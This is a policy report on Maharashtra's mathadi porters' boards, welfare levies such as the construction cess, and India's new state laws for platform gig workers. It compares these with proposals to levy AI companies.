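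Suppose 20 porters unload 1,000 sacks at an agreed rate of 10 rupees a sack. The merchant sends the board 10,000 rupees in wages, plus a levy that pays for benefits and running costs. If the porters share equally, the board owes each of them 500 rupees, less a contribution to a retirement fund. Because the money passes through the board, the board can compare what the merchant paid with the agreed rate. It can also demand a deposit of about a month's wages from a merchant who pays late, add a surcharge of up to 10 per cent for repeated lateness, and stop sending porters to a merchant who doesn't pay the levy.

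Inspectors can enter premises, question porters and seize wage records. Marshall and colleagues found that some inspectors were former porters or porters' relatives, who know from experience how merchants underpay. But porters in Dhule, in the north of the state, complained to Chikarmane and Narayanan that none of their own people had ever been appointed to the board's staff.

The board also hears disputes about money. It can summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence on oath, and after hearing both sides it fixes the sum owed. Under the Act, no court may question the order, and the state can collect the debt as it collects overdue land tax. This spares a porter years of litigation. However, a labour court will hear a prosecution only if an inspector or another authorised person files the complaint, so a porter cannot start one alone if the board does nothing.

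### How many porters the boards reach

A state inquiry in 2018 counted 115,963 workers and 72,449 employers registered with 36 boards, or fewer than two porters per business. Mumbai's board for metal and paper markets had about twice as many businesses (6,368) as porters (3,189). The ratios are low because a porter may serve many merchants, which is also why an ordinary employment contract would not suit the work.

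The boards' coverage is best measured against the number of businesses that use porters in the trades and places where the Act applies, but nobody seems to have counted them. The inquiry instead compared the registered employers with the 37,100 factories and 2,683,893 businesses recorded in the state, which gives coverage of under 3 per cent. This understates coverage, because the total includes businesses that don't use porters, such as hairdressers and accountants, and many firms that move goods but are outside the listed trades. A senior board official guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of employers were registered.

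Estimates of the number of unregistered porters are not much better. Union leaders, officials, employers and workers told Chikarmane and Narayanan that between 30 and 80 per cent worked outside the boards. Applied to the 2018 count, that would mean a total of about 166,000 to 580,000 porters. Mukherji estimates that there are three million, of whom about 100,000 are registered. These estimates are too far apart to show whether the boards reach most porters or only a small minority.

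Some registered porters get little from their boards. The Ahmednagar board had 10,782 registered porters in February 2023, but only 3,050 were active. When Marshall and colleagues compared Pune and Aurangabad, each had around 8,500 registered workers. In Pune 7,000 were active, while in Aurangabad only 2,000 collected their wages through the board.

The 2018 inquiry also found that merchants under every board mostly paid porters in cash and sent only the levy to the board. This lets merchants understate wages to pay less levy, and makes it harder for the board to check that porters got the agreed rate. But some porters prefer cash because they distrust banks or don't want the board to deduct loan repayments.

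Enforcement is weak partly because the boards are short of staff. Of 583 approved posts across the boards, 313 were vacant in 2018, and the board for Mumbai's cloth markets had filled 7 of 62. Pune had one inspector for about 8,000 registered workers. The levy pays the boards' staff, so a shortage of tax money cannot explain the vacancies, but the boards need the state's approval to hire. Fines did not deter merchants. Porters in Dhule said merchants would rather pay a penalty of 400 or 500 rupees than the agreed wages.

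It isn't clear how many boards function. Marshall and colleagues' interviewees said that only 14 of 34 were active, and *The Mathadi Model and Gig Work Regulation* (Anjali S., 2026) found only 26 boards in official records.

Even so, registered porters have gained retirement savings, compensation for injuries and someone to complain to. Adhav said that before the Act, people treated them as *upare*, unwanted outsiders. Some merchants value the boards too. One who had represented employers at state level for 20 years said traders didn't mind paying porters a little extra because they got peace in return.

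### Boards of one

In 1972 the legislature added section 6A for cases where porters or employers refuse to nominate representatives. The state may then appoint one person as the entire board, with all its powers. The section also allows this "for any reasons whatsoever", and the one-person board can continue indefinitely, until a full board takes over. In other cases the Act sets time limits. The state has 90 days to fill a vacant seat, and if it dismisses a board for failing in its duties, it has to form a new one within 12 months, or 18 at most.

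Former members told Chikarmane and Narayanan that almost all the boards had been one-person boards for more than 20 years, and the state's inquiry confirmed this in 2018. That person is normally a labour department official, often with other duties. The official in charge at Dhule covered four districts. Subhash Lomte, general secretary of the porters' federation, told Mukherji that in many districts the government had not replaced members for 10 to 15 years after their terms ended.

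A one-person board can still collect wages and pay benefits, and Adhav defended it on those grounds, although he wanted full boards back. A senior labour official argued that close consultation continued even without formal meetings. But porters can vote on a full board, while an official who only consults them can ignore what they say. In disputes, representatives of both sides take part in a full board's decision, whereas a one-person board leaves it to the official who runs the office. That official decides what a merchant owes and issues an order that the Act shields from the courts.

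Governments of different parties have kept this arrangement, so ideology doesn't explain it. The labour lawyer Ram Sharmale told Chikarmane and Narayanan that it suits both politicians and civil servants. Without full boards, he said, the government tells the boards by telephone which banks to put their money in, and tells those banks to buy the state's bonds. This is one lawyer's account, but it is plausible because about a billion rupees a year passes through the Pune board alone.

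Appointing members does not guarantee that porters have a voice. Aurangabad had a full board from 2013 to 2017, but a former representative said the members were politically connected and mostly knew nothing about the work. Porters could not vote them out. Since 1990, members have served at the pleasure of the state government, which can remove a workers' representative it believes no longer represents workers adequately.

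The 2018 inquiry proposed merging all the boards into a single state board, with outside audits and a senior civil servant in charge. That might reduce fraud, but it would also move decisions about a district's markets further from the porters and merchants who work in them.

### Why Pune was different

Pune and neighbouring Pimpri Chinchwad had full boards at various times, most recently from 2019 until June 2022. Even these exceptions were insecure, because the state reconstitutes the boards whenever the government changes. From June 2022 to March 2023, Maharashtra had no full boards.

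The Hamal Panchayat is the most likely reason for Pune's better record. It had negotiated with the merchants before the Act existed, so the board gave legal force to a relationship that already worked. The union also gave porters reasons to stay in it. It runs a school for their children and health checks at its office, secured land and flats near the market, and opened 12 cheap canteens that employ porters' widows, according to Anjali S. Some of these are selective incentives, in Olson's terms. Because of these benefits, the union doesn't depend on the board to keep its members together, and can keep pressing the government when the board seats are empty.

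Geography also helped, because many of Pune's porters work in one large wholesale market, where they see each other and the merchants every day. Mumbai has 11 boards for separate trades, and some of them closed when their markets shrank. Pune's board covered all the trades, so it was unaffected when the city's coal market shrank.

*Corporatism for the Informal Economy* (Marshall, Shamir and colleagues, 2026) treats the Pune board as a form of corporatism, a system in which the state brings organised workers and businesses together to negotiate binding rules. In practice, this depends on both sides already being organised. The paper compares Pune with Aurangabad and concludes that boards "do not overcome or compensate for the lack of mobilisation". That seems right, though two cities are a small sample and the Hamal Panchayat was a partner in the study.

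### Closed gangs, sold jobs and extortion

Registered jobs are valuable, and the porters who hold them tend to keep others out. When a member of a gang dies or resigns, two-thirds of the remaining members must approve a replacement. The 2018 inquiry found that gangs often preferred to share the work among themselves instead. A national labour commission had made a similar complaint in 2002. It added that registered porters sent substitutes to do their work and that employers could not always get the job done as they wanted.

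Migrants from other states have the most difficulty registering. Porters admitted to Chikarmane and Narayanan that nobody tried to register these migrants, while board officials said they had never refused one. Both statements can be true, because the board has no one to refuse if existing members don't put newcomers forward and inspectors don't look for them. A porter who resigns cannot register again, and in Ahmednagar resignations averaged 203 a year against 198 new registrations.

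Porters also sell their places. A buyer might pay 100,000 rupees (about $1,250) for a poorly paid place and up to a million for one of the best. One porter said that some people gave their places to relatives or friends for nothing, and that neither the union nor the board was involved in the sales. The price is a rough measure of how much better a registered job is than an unregistered one, and so of the boards' success. At these prices, a poor newcomer may have to borrow heavily to get protection that the law offers for one rupee. Porters get no proper pension, so an older porter whose knees or back have given out may be tempted to sell. Others keep their place and pay an assistant to carry the loads.

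Employers' main complaint is extortion. People who say they are mathadi workers block the loading of trucks until a company pays them. Porters, employers and officials agreed that this happens more in industrial areas than in the old markets. An employer who had sat on the Aurangabad board said that harassment by politically connected unions had forced him to close some of his units. Companies' own staff are also said to bill for porters who don't exist.

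Lomte asked in reply whether the companies that complain have registered. If they had, he said, the federation could have dealt with the problem, but 90 per cent of firms in the state's industrial estates have not. This is reasonable, since a company outside the system has no official list of porters to check the men at its gate against. But it doesn't help a registered employer whose board consists of one overworked official. Registration is also open to abuse. Most of the porters Marshall's team interviewed about Aurangabad said that the board took bribes from companies to leave them out.

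### Changes to the Act since 2023

In April 2023 the legislature raised the maximum fine under the Act from 500 rupees to 500,000, with up to 5,000 more for each day an offence continues. A fine that large would no longer be cheaper than paying the agreed rate. But an inspector still has to bring the case, and the board's chair can now accept half the maximum fine instead of a prosecution for a first breach of a scheme.

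The April 2025 amendment was more controversial. The labour minister, Akash Phundkar, said it would remove "bogus workers" from the registers and stop gangs from extorting money. The federation protested that nobody had consulted it and that nothing in the amendment dealt with extortion. It objected particularly to a new definition of manual work as physical work done without the help of any machine. Lomte pointed out that porters often lift loads onto machines. As forklifts spread, a company could use the definition to argue that the people who load them fall outside the Act.

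Another, less noticed change in 2025 concerns a state advisory committee, on which workers and employers also have seats, that is supposed to advise the government on how it applies the Act. The government may now act without that advice whenever the committee is "not functional for any reason". Since the government appoints the committee, it can avoid the duty to consult by leaving the seats empty, much as it has done with the boards. The legislature did not change section 6A.

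In September 2026 Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis told a porters' rally that the state would not repeal the Act and had begun to restructure all 36 boards, according to IANS's *Mathadi Act to stay; 3,000 workers to get homes in Wadala* (2026). Restructuring could mean filling the workers' seats again, or creating the single state board that the 2018 inquiry proposed, which would have nearly the opposite effect. The cabinet has since approved further amendments to bring the Act into line with India's new national labour codes, according to Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra Cabinet Approves Amendments To Mathadi And Private Security Guards Acts* (2026).

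Porters did get one improvement in 2026, a 50-kilogram limit on the sacks they carry, which is about half of what they had often lifted. Unions and traders both agreed to the limit, which follows a 1999 central government directive, according to Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra Govt To Enforce 50 Kg Load Limit For Mathadi Workers* (2026). The state labour department, rather than the boards, put the limit into effect.

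### Town Vending Committees

Under India's Street Vendors Act of 2014, street vendors elect representatives to Town Vending Committees. These representatives must make up at least 40 per cent of a committee's members, and at least a third of the representatives must be women. The municipal commissioner or chief executive chairs the committee, and the other members come from bodies such as the police, the planning authority, traders' associations and residents' groups. The committee surveys the town's vendors, issues their certificates and recommends where they may trade.

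These representatives are elected, so they are more answerable to vendors than the porters' nominees are to porters. But they have less power on the committee, because the other members can outvote them. There is some justification for this, since a stall on a pavement also affects pedestrians and shopkeepers, who have their own claim to be heard, while a merchant and a porter can settle the price of moving a sack between themselves. Vendors also have less leverage than porters, because merchants need someone to carry their goods, while many city officials would be happy to see the vendors go.

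StreetNet, the vendors' federation, has wanted something closer to real bargaining. *Collective Bargaining in the Informal Economy* (Horn 2015) describes research that the federation commissioned in 2012 with member organisations in six countries, including Senegal and Nicaragua. The research produced a model for a local forum in which traders would negotiate collectively with the authorities.

The Indian committees have been slow to form. Vendors can't vote without an electoral roll, the roll depends on a survey, and the Act assigns the survey to the committee that the vendors are supposed to help elect. Many towns therefore nominated the first vendor members themselves. The Centre for Civil Society, a think tank in Delhi, found some years after the Act passed that only about a third of towns had a committee. Mumbai held its first election in August 2024, ten years late. About 32,000 vendors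 were eligible to vote, although some 99,000 had come forward in the city's 2014 survey.

The Street Vendors Act handles official delay better than the Mathadi Act. A town may not evict existing vendors until it has finished its survey and issued certificates. City authorities have often cleared pavements anyway, but a vendor can challenge the breach in court. A porter whose board has had no members for 15 years has no such protection, because section 6A makes this legal.

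## Levies and welfare funds: who pays and for what

Maharashtra's porters' boards kept collecting money from merchants even when a single official ran almost all of them. The money comes from a *levy*, a charge set by law for a stated purpose and often called a *cess* in Indian law. It goes into a *welfare fund*, which pays benefits to registered workers.

Social insurance normally relies on an employment contract to identify who must contribute and for whom. Porters have no such contract, and the Mathadi Act instead puts a levy on the use of their labour. Whoever engages a registered porter owes the levy, whether that is a trader, an agent or a contractor, and the state contributes nothing. Chikarmane and Narayanan defend the levy on the principle that people who benefit from work should help pay for the worker's protection.

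### Choosing what to charge

Without a contract, a levy must be calculated on something else that can be measured, such as the wages for a job, the number of goods produced, the cost of a building or the price of a sale. This is called the base of the levy.

A levy on wages rises with each worker's earnings, so the fund can credit the money to the person who earned it. But the levy raises less money when there is less work. Porters in Dhule, for example, lost loading jobs when the state began delivering subsidised grain straight to the shops. A merchant who replaces ten porters with a forklift stops paying both their wages and the levy, so the fund loses income when porters need it most.

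A levy on output avoids this problem, because a manufacturer owes the same on a thousand bidis whether people or machines rolled them. Its income depends on sales. A levy on building costs also still raises money after mechanisation, since the cost includes cement and steel as well as labour, but it raises less when construction slows.

*The Welfare Fund for Construction Workers in Tamil Nadu* (Krishnamurthy and Nair, 2003) describes 18 funds in the Indian state of Kerala, where employers paid either 10 to 25 per cent of wages or 1 per cent of turnover. Workers contributed about 10 per cent of their wages on average. India's new platform levies, of 1 to 5 per cent, mostly apply to turnover or individual payments. A charge on each sale is easy to collect when software already records the sale, but courts may strike it down. In September 2026 the Karnataka High Court quashed a 2 per cent cess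 on cinema tickets, according to a headline carried with Business Standard's *Centre pushes states to digitise BOCW jobs, welfare, cess collection* (2026).

The person who sends in the levy may not bear its cost. Suppose a merchant used to pay a gang 1,000 rupees for a job, and would pay at most 1,200 before finding another way to move the goods. With a 35 per cent levy on wages, he can offer the porters at most about 889 rupees, with another 311 going to the board. He pays 200 rupees more than before, and the porters give up 111 rupees in cash for benefits that cost 311 to provide. Nobody knows the real split in Maharashtra. Where a full board exists, porters can at least protect themselves, because they negotiate the piece rate and the levy in the same place. Baba Adhav defended the levy on more practical grounds, saying years of experience had shown that traders would not obey ordinary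 labour laws, so porters had to look for an alternative.

### What 1,000 rupees of wages pays for

Pune's board charges 35 per cent, so a merchant who owes 1,000 rupees in wages sends the board 1,350. The table shows how the board divides the extra 350 rupees and how Aurangabad's board divides its 30 per cent.

| Purpose | Pune (rupees) | Aurangabad (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Provident fund (retirement savings) | 120 | 120 |
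| Gratuity (lump sum for years of service) | 50 | 20 |
| Diwali bonus | 115 | 83 |
| Paid leave and holidays | 30 | 7 |
| Injury compensation | 10 | 10 |
| Administration | 25 | 60 |
| **Total** | **350** | **300** |

In Pune, 315 of the 350 rupees return to porters as savings, a bonus or paid time off. Most of the levy is therefore deferred pay, which is useful to people who find it hard to save. Only 10 rupees go towards injury insurance. Claims are few, so the board uses the surplus to help with medical bills, paying up to 20,000 rupees for a hospital stay and 50,000 for a major illness such as cancer. Porters were unimpressed, and told Chikarmane and Narayanan that 95 per cent of them bought their own medical insurance instead of using the board's hospital.

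Merchants pay less in Aurangabad than in Pune, but a fifth of the levy there goes to administration, compared with about a fourteenth in Pune. This is probably because far fewer porters are paid through the Aurangabad board, so each accounts for a larger share of its running costs.

### The construction workers' cess

Construction workers' unions campaigned for years for a national law. In July 1992 one union led a seven-kilometre march to the Tamil Nadu government's offices (Upadhyaya 2022, *Registration, Expenditure and Audit Trends*). Under two Acts that Parliament passed in 1996, builders pay 1 to 2 per cent of a project's cost, excluding land, and a tripartite board in each state spends the money on registered workers.

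The construction cess is much smaller relative to wages than the porters' levy. VVGNLI and Indus Action (2026), a government labour institute and a non-profit, estimate that builders owed 531 billion rupees in 2022–23 even at the 1 per cent rate, and that states collected only 154 billion. On the same figures, the industry's wage bill was about 14.8 trillion rupees, so the cess owed was about 3.6 per cent of wages and the cess collected about 1 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for porters in Pune. The estimate of what builders owe is somewhat too high because it includes small private houses that are exempt, but part of the shortfall is real. Some builders under-report their costs or report nothing, and auditors have found local authorities applying the wrong rate or keeping the money.

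States have not spent even what they collect. From the start of the cess to March 2024, they collected 1.12 trillion rupees and spent 642 billion, according to the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Utilization of Labour Cess Funds* (2024). With interest and other receipts, 660 billion remained, or about 11,700 rupees for each registered worker. The balance had reached 770 billion rupees by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks states to use ₹77,000 crore BOCW cess for workers’ welfare* (2026). Figures compiled by the think tank IMPRI show that the share of the cess spent rose from 23 per cent in 2017 to about 58 per cent. But collections grew so much that the unspent amount still roughly doubled.

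States vary widely in how much of the levy they spend. Kerala had spent everything it collected, and West Bengal less than 3 per cent. Delhi had registered only 92,000 workers and held 43 billion rupees, about 464,000 rupees per registered worker. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *₹3,000 Crore Construction Workers' Cess Lying Unutilised* that in October 2026 the Delhi High Court demanded a plan for using some 30 billion rupees that were still unspent.

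One important reason is that cess payments aren't linked to individual workers. A merchant in Pune pays the levy on a particular porter's wages, but a builder pays the cess when the authorities approve the building plans, and trade unionists told Upadhyaya that officials don't ask for a list of workers then. Workers have to register separately and prove that they did construction work for at least 90 days in the past year. Migrants and people hired by the day at street-corner labour markets often cannot prove this, while states with looser checks register people who are not construction workers. VVGNLI and Indus Action recommend a phone app in which employers would scan a worker's code to record each job. This might work for large sites, but a contractor who wants to hide his workers has no reason to use it.

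Governments were also slow. Karnataka took ten years to issue its rules, and by 2013 its board had registered only 18 per cent of the state's estimated construction workers. In 2020 national auditors reported that the board could not say how many people had renewed their registration or what it had paid out under each scheme. It has since improved, and by March 2024 had spent about 65 per cent of what it had collected.

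The central government now wants states to spend more. According to Business Standard's *Security cover* (2026), officials are considering using the surplus to pay a pension to people who have worked in construction for at least ten years. The states control the money, so they would have to agree. They would also have to find a way to identify who qualifies.

### Bidi workers and domestic workers

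From 1976 the central government charged manufacturers a cess on every thousand bidis. Because the cess was on the product, a manufacturer owed it even if he denied employing the women who rolled the bidis. The fund paid for benefits such as clinics, scholarships and housing. But Krishnamurthy and Nair point out that it provided nothing for sickness, injury at work, maternity or old age, the main risks social insurance normally covers.

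India abolished the cess in July 2017, along with many others, when it introduced a national goods and services tax. The labour ministry now pays for the benefits out of its general budget, through its Labour Welfare Scheme. The ministry describes the scheme as "demand driven" and lists it among those that spent less than planned in 2024–25, according to *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Labour, Textiles and Skill Development. Bidi workers still get benefits, but the law no longer reserves a source of money for them, so their benefits compete for funding with everything else in the ministry's budget.

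Maharashtra's welfare board for domestic workers has never had a cess. The 2009 law that created it gave it no revenue of its own, so it relies on state grants. Households that employ domestic workers pay nothing. Chikarmane and Narayanan found that the board had not delivered the promised benefits because it lacked money. Gujarat's board for other informal workers has a similar problem, according to IDR's *Do India's labour codes address informal workers' needs?* (2025).

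A levy is hard to collect from households, because each may employ a cleaner for an hour a day and pay in cash, and none needs a permit. It would also fall on a great many voters, which probably matters more. A government grant lets politicians avoid a dispute with those voters, but workers then have to argue for the money again in every budget.

### Compensation and capacity

These funds mainly pay people who are injured, ill or old. A levy could also pay for organising and investigation, including the work of lawyers, inspectors and people who can analyse pay records.

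The porters' boards spend a little on this, since the administrative share of the levy pays for inspectors. If the billion rupees that pass through Pune's board each year are all wages and levy, that share is roughly 18 million rupees a year. The board had only 13 of its 24 approved staff in 2018. The table includes nothing for the porters' union, although the union is the most likely reason the Pune board works better than others.

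A levy for organising would partly solve Olson's problem, because nobody could benefit without paying. If each of the 200,000 delivery riders in the earlier example made 50 deliveries a week, a charge of about 0.06 cents per delivery would raise the $300,000 for their campaign in a year.

Who held the money would then matter a great deal. A government could leave posts empty, as Maharashtra has done, and an organisation that depends on a grant from its opponent may hesitate to attack it. Giving the money to a membership-based organisation would avoid some of these problems. But an organisation with a guaranteed income has less need to recruit members or keep them satisfied, so part of the money should probably depend on dues that members choose to pay.

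A porter with a broken leg needs compensation to cover this month's rent more urgently than he needs statistical help. But for a benefit claimant who doesn't know that a model scored her, the capacity to investigate has to come first, because she can't apply for compensation until somebody has examined the system and found the error.

### Whether the payer has to change anything

One objection to a levy is that it lets a business pay and carry on as before, and the porters' levy gives this some support. A merchant in Pune pays 10 rupees in every 1,000 for injuries, whether his porters carry 50-kilogram or 100-kilogram sacks. The levy helped pay for injured workers, but it took a rule to reduce the load. Porters had been covered by the levy for decades and were still carrying the heavier sacks when the state moved to enforce a weight limit in 2026.

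A levy can change behaviour if the charge rises with the harm. Insurers in many countries charge employers more for injury cover when their workers have more accidents. A board could do the same with merchants if it recorded injuries honestly and the difference in charges was large enough for them to notice. This would be harder with AI systems, because many harms go unrecorded and several organisations may share responsibility for a single harm.

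The objection is stronger against the construction cess than against the porters' boards. A builder who has paid the cess has no further dealings with the fund, whereas a merchant has to keep dealing with a board that also sets piece rates and can stop sending him porters. So the powers that come with the levy do more to change behaviour than the levy itself.

Funds can also become dependent on what they tax. The bidi workers' fund depended on people continuing to smoke bidis. Similarly, a fund financed by a share of an AI system's revenue would lose income if the developer withdrew the system, even if the affected people wanted it withdrawn.

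### Proposals to charge AI companies

Like the construction cess, most of the recent proposals for AI would raise money without giving the recipients power over the systems. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with the news site Axios. Each time a customer paid to use a model, perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it. The tax would be simple to collect, because AI companies already meter use in tokens, small pieces of text. But the recipients would have no say over the models, and Amodei did not propose reserving the money for people a model had harmed.

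US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" in an October 2025 report by his Senate committee staff. Large companies would pay it when they replaced workers with machines, and the money would help the workers who were harmed. The report also proposed that employees elect some of the directors of large companies. This would give employees some influence over whether their own company adopts an AI system, but it would not help a data worker at a foreign subcontractor or a tenant rejected by a landlord's software.

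In December 2025, an Indian government committee made the proposal closest to a welfare fund. AI developers would pay a share of their revenue for training on copyrighted work, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A single body made up of copyright holders' organisations would collect the money and share it among writers, musicians and other creators. Creators would have some control over the fund, more than under the other two proposals. But the licence would be compulsory, so writers could no longer refuse to let developers use their books.

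## India's boards for platform workers and what they can ask of an algorithm

Four Indian states have adapted the porters' system to people who get their work through an app. Rajasthan passed the first law in 2023, followed by Karnataka and Bihar in 2025 and Telangana in 2026. Each law creates a board, a register of workers and a levy on platforms. In *New Digital Terrains, New Struggles*, Anousha and Bhargav cite a government estimate that India has 12 million gig and platform workers.

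Sources differ on whether a fifth state, Jharkhand, has passed its bill. Anjali S. lists it as pending, but Vision IAS's *Telangana Assembly passes Gig Workers Bill* (2026), a news summary for exam candidates, counts it as passed. Anjali S.'s list is probably out of date, because it also shows Telangana's Act as a bill.

### Who sits on the boards

The table compares the porters' board in Pune with the boards described in *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* and *The Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act* (2026).

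| Seats | Pune porters | Karnataka | Telangana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Businesses or platforms | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Officials and ministers | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Civil society or experts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **15** | **19** |

The cap on officials used for porters would allow only two on each of the new boards, but Karnataka's board has five and Telangana's has nine. If workers and platforms voted together, they could outvote everyone else on Karnataka's board by eight to seven, but on Telangana's board the officials alone outnumber workers and platforms combined. Each state's labour minister chairs its board and has a casting vote.

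The state government nominates the workers' representatives, as it does for porters, and workers can neither elect nor remove them. But neither Act has an equivalent of section 6A, which let Maharashtra replace whole boards with one official. Both boards must meet at least once a quarter.

A meeting of Telangana's board needs only a third of the members, so seven officials could hold one without any workers or platforms present. Karnataka's rules require half of each group to attend, according to South First's *Karnataka Platform-Based Gig Workers Act 2025 rules notified* (2026). This stops officials from meeting without the workers, but it also lets three of the four platform representatives block a meeting by staying away. They could not keep doing this indefinitely, because a member who misses more than three meetings in a row without permission loses the seat.

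### Registration

These laws improve on older ones most in how workers are registered. Under the older laws, a construction worker must prove 90 days of work to join a welfare fund, and a porter needs the approval of an existing gang. Under both new Acts, the platform must give the board its full list of workers within 45 days of the law taking effect. The board then issues each worker an identity number that is valid on every platform, no matter how long the person has worked. Benefits may still depend on completing a minimum number of jobs each quarter, though Telangana waives this minimum if a worker dies on the job.

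Platforms must also send a record of every payment to a government system, and in Telangana they must do so in real time. If this works, officials will know what each worker earned from each job. The porters' boards often don't know this, because merchants pay in cash. Karnataka can let platforms report their own figures each quarter until its system is running.

Both Acts probably exclude data workers who label images at home for clients abroad, even though they list "content and media services" among the trades they cover. This is because they define a platform as a service that organises work people do "at a certain location", which fits a rider or a beautician.

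### What 1,000 rupees of pay brings in

Karnataka's Act allows the state to charge platforms 1 to 5 per cent of what they pay a worker for each job, and the state set the levy at 1 to 1.5 per cent. A platform therefore owes 10 to 15 rupees on 1,000 rupees of pay, while a merchant in Pune owes 350 rupees on the same amount.

The sum may be lower still, because the Act allows a cap on each transaction. The News Minute's *Karnataka HC stays coercive action against Swiggy, Zomato, Zepto over Gig Workers* gives the fee as 50 paise (half a rupee) for a two-wheeler trip or delivery, 75 paise for a three-wheeler and one rupee for a four-wheeler. These are probably the caps. If so, four car trips that earn a driver 1,000 rupees add only 4 rupees to the fund.

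A charge on each transaction could also make a bike-taxi company with many cheap trips owe much more than a company that earns the same revenue from a few expensive jobs. Business Standard's *Turnover-linked levy could be fairer for gig workers than payouts* (2026) therefore favours a levy on turnover.

Telangana planned a levy of 1 to 2 per cent to pay for insurance, pensions and maternity benefits, according to South First's *Telangana Assembly passes comprehensive Gig Workers Welfare Bill* (2026). The state's Act forbids platforms from deducting the levy from pay they owe under contracts made before the law, but this does not stop a platform from offering 49.50 rupees for the next delivery instead of 50. A rider, unlike a porter in Pune, has no negotiations in which to resist such a cut.

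Both states limit administration to 5 per cent of the money, which guards against running costs as high as those of Aurangabad's porters' board. But in Karnataka this leaves the board at most 75 paise for administration from the levy on 1,000 rupees of pay, compared with 25 rupees in Pune. Unless the state adds its own money, the board would struggle to hire people who can examine a pay algorithm.

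### What platforms must disclose

Karnataka's disclosure rule only requires a platform to tell workers, in simple language, about "the procedure to seek information" on the automated systems that affect their fares, earnings and ratings. The Act doesn't specify what the platform must tell workers who ask, and leaves that to later rules.

The state's 2024 draft was stronger. MediaNama's *Algorithmic transparency under Karnataka's Gig Workers Bill* says workers could have demanded the main factors used to assign and assess work, the grounds for refusing them work, and details of the rating system. Platforms would also have had to explain how they categorised workers and used their data, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill*. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents many platforms, asked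 the government to "tone down" these provisions, as Pratap reported in *Nasscom and IAMAI raise issues with Karnataka Gig Workers Bill*. The final version is narrower, but the timing alone does not prove that lobbying was the reason.

Telangana's wording is almost the same as Karnataka's but adds two useful provisions. A worker can raise a dispute if a platform fails to provide information the worker asked for, which implies a right to an answer. Platforms must also give 14 days' notice of any "material change" in an automated system, whereas Karnataka requires such notice only for changes to the contract.

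In Telangana, the delivery app that changed how it rounds distances would arguably have to tell its riders two weeks beforehand, so they could compare notes and object before losing any money. But the Act does not define a "material" change or say how much detail the notice must contain. A worker who dislikes the change may leave without losing existing entitlements, which doesn't help much in a city with only one or two apps.

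Gupta's *Beyond the app* calls Telangana's transparency safeguards strong. That seems generous, because the law mostly sets out how workers can request information, though its notice rule is a real improvement.

Both Acts also require platforms to take measures against discrimination by their automated systems, including on grounds of caste, gender and disability. Neither requires platforms to test for discrimination or publish the results. A woman who gets fewer jobs than her male colleagues can't see what the app offered them, so she has little chance of proving discrimination. The state could investigate by combining the register with the payment records, but South First reports that Karnataka's rules allow workers' data to be used only for analysing social security benefits, which would seem to rule this out there.

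### Whether a board can change an algorithm

Neither the Karnataka nor the Telangana board can order a platform to change its algorithm. The Karnataka Act lists ten functions for the board, most of them about registering people, checking the levy and running benefit schemes. The function closest to oversight of algorithms is a power to ask platforms for aggregated data about the work done through them. Telangana's list is similar, except that the government can add powers later. The government could perhaps use this to give the board some authority over automated systems, but platforms would probably challenge that in court.

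The boards and governments have some indirect influence. In Karnataka, the board makes the final decision on a worker's complaint about pay, deductions or suspension. If the software wrongly deducts 50 rupees from a rider, the board can presumably order the platform to pay it back. But the ruling would apply only to that rider, and the software could make the same deduction from someone else. Olson's argument suggested that people would pursue their own losses and leave the underlying rule alone, and Karnataka's complaints system also deals only with individual losses.

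Telangana's government has a potentially stronger power to set standard rates of pay for platform workers, either for everyone or by type of service, skill or area. A platform could then not pay less than the standard rate, even if it kept its pay formula secret. For many riders this would matter more than an explanation of the formula. However, the board has no formal part in setting the rates.

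### Suspensions and complaints

The rules on suspension are the strongest part of both laws. They apply whenever a platform blocks a worker's account or restricts access to work, even briefly. In Karnataka, the contract must list every ground for doing so, and the platform must give written reasons, 14 days' notice and a fair chance to respond. It can act immediately only in cases that include bodily harm, and the worker can appeal. Taken literally, the rule would stop an app from automatically locking out a rider for an hour after several refused orders.

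Telangana requires platforms to give seven days' notice before blocking a worker, but lets them act immediately if they foresee a physical or mental threat to a customer. This exception is much wider than Karnataka's. Women workers told Anousha and Bhargav that when a customer accuses them of harassment, the platform blocks them at once and then contacts only the customer. A platform could probably defend that practice under Telangana's wording, but would find it harder to do so in Karnataka unless somebody had been hurt.

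A worker in Karnataka first complains to a committee set up by the platform. The committee has 14 days to send a written report, although another clause in the same section gives it 45. If the report doesn't arrive or doesn't satisfy the worker, the complaint goes to the board. Telangana's Act requires a committee only at platforms with at least 100 workers, gives it 30 days, and provides no appeal from it. The government's grievance officer hears complaints about welfare benefits, not about the platform's decisions, so a worker who loses before the platform's committee has to look for help outside the Act.

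Both Acts also require a human contact whom workers can reach in a language they know. This responds to a common complaint. One beautician, whom Anousha and Bhargav call Saranya, said workers who report a problem listen to an AI voice for half an hour and then get no help.

The penalties are unlikely to deter a large platform. Karnataka can fine a company up to 5,000 rupees for a first breach and 100,000 for later ones, while the maximum under the porters' law is now 500,000. Telangana is tougher on unpaid levies, and from the fourth offence the fine is five times the amount due. But its penalty section covers only unpaid fees and missing returns or information, and sets no fine for wrongly suspending a worker. As with the porters' boards, only an official can start a prosecution.

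### How much of the porters' model survived

Anjali S. argues that the new laws copy the parts of the porters' boards that are easiest to administer, such as registers, welfare funds and seats for each side, but leave out most of the parts that changed the balance of power between porters and merchants.

The biggest omission from the new laws is pay. Platforms still set the pay for each job, and Anjali S. writes that the laws contain no wage regulation. Telangana is a partial exception because its government can now set standard rates, but there is no sign that it has done so. The government also would not have to negotiate those rates with workers, although negotiating rates was the main purpose of the porters' boards.

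The new laws also do not guarantee platform workers the right to organise. Pune's board worked largely because the porters had a strong union, and platforms can detect and punish organising more easily than the merchants there could. Workers told Anousha and Bhargav that company executives had joined their group chats and later confronted them with their own voice messages. Platforms had also blocked accounts after strikes. Without protection from such retaliation, few workers may be willing to publicly back their representatives on a board.

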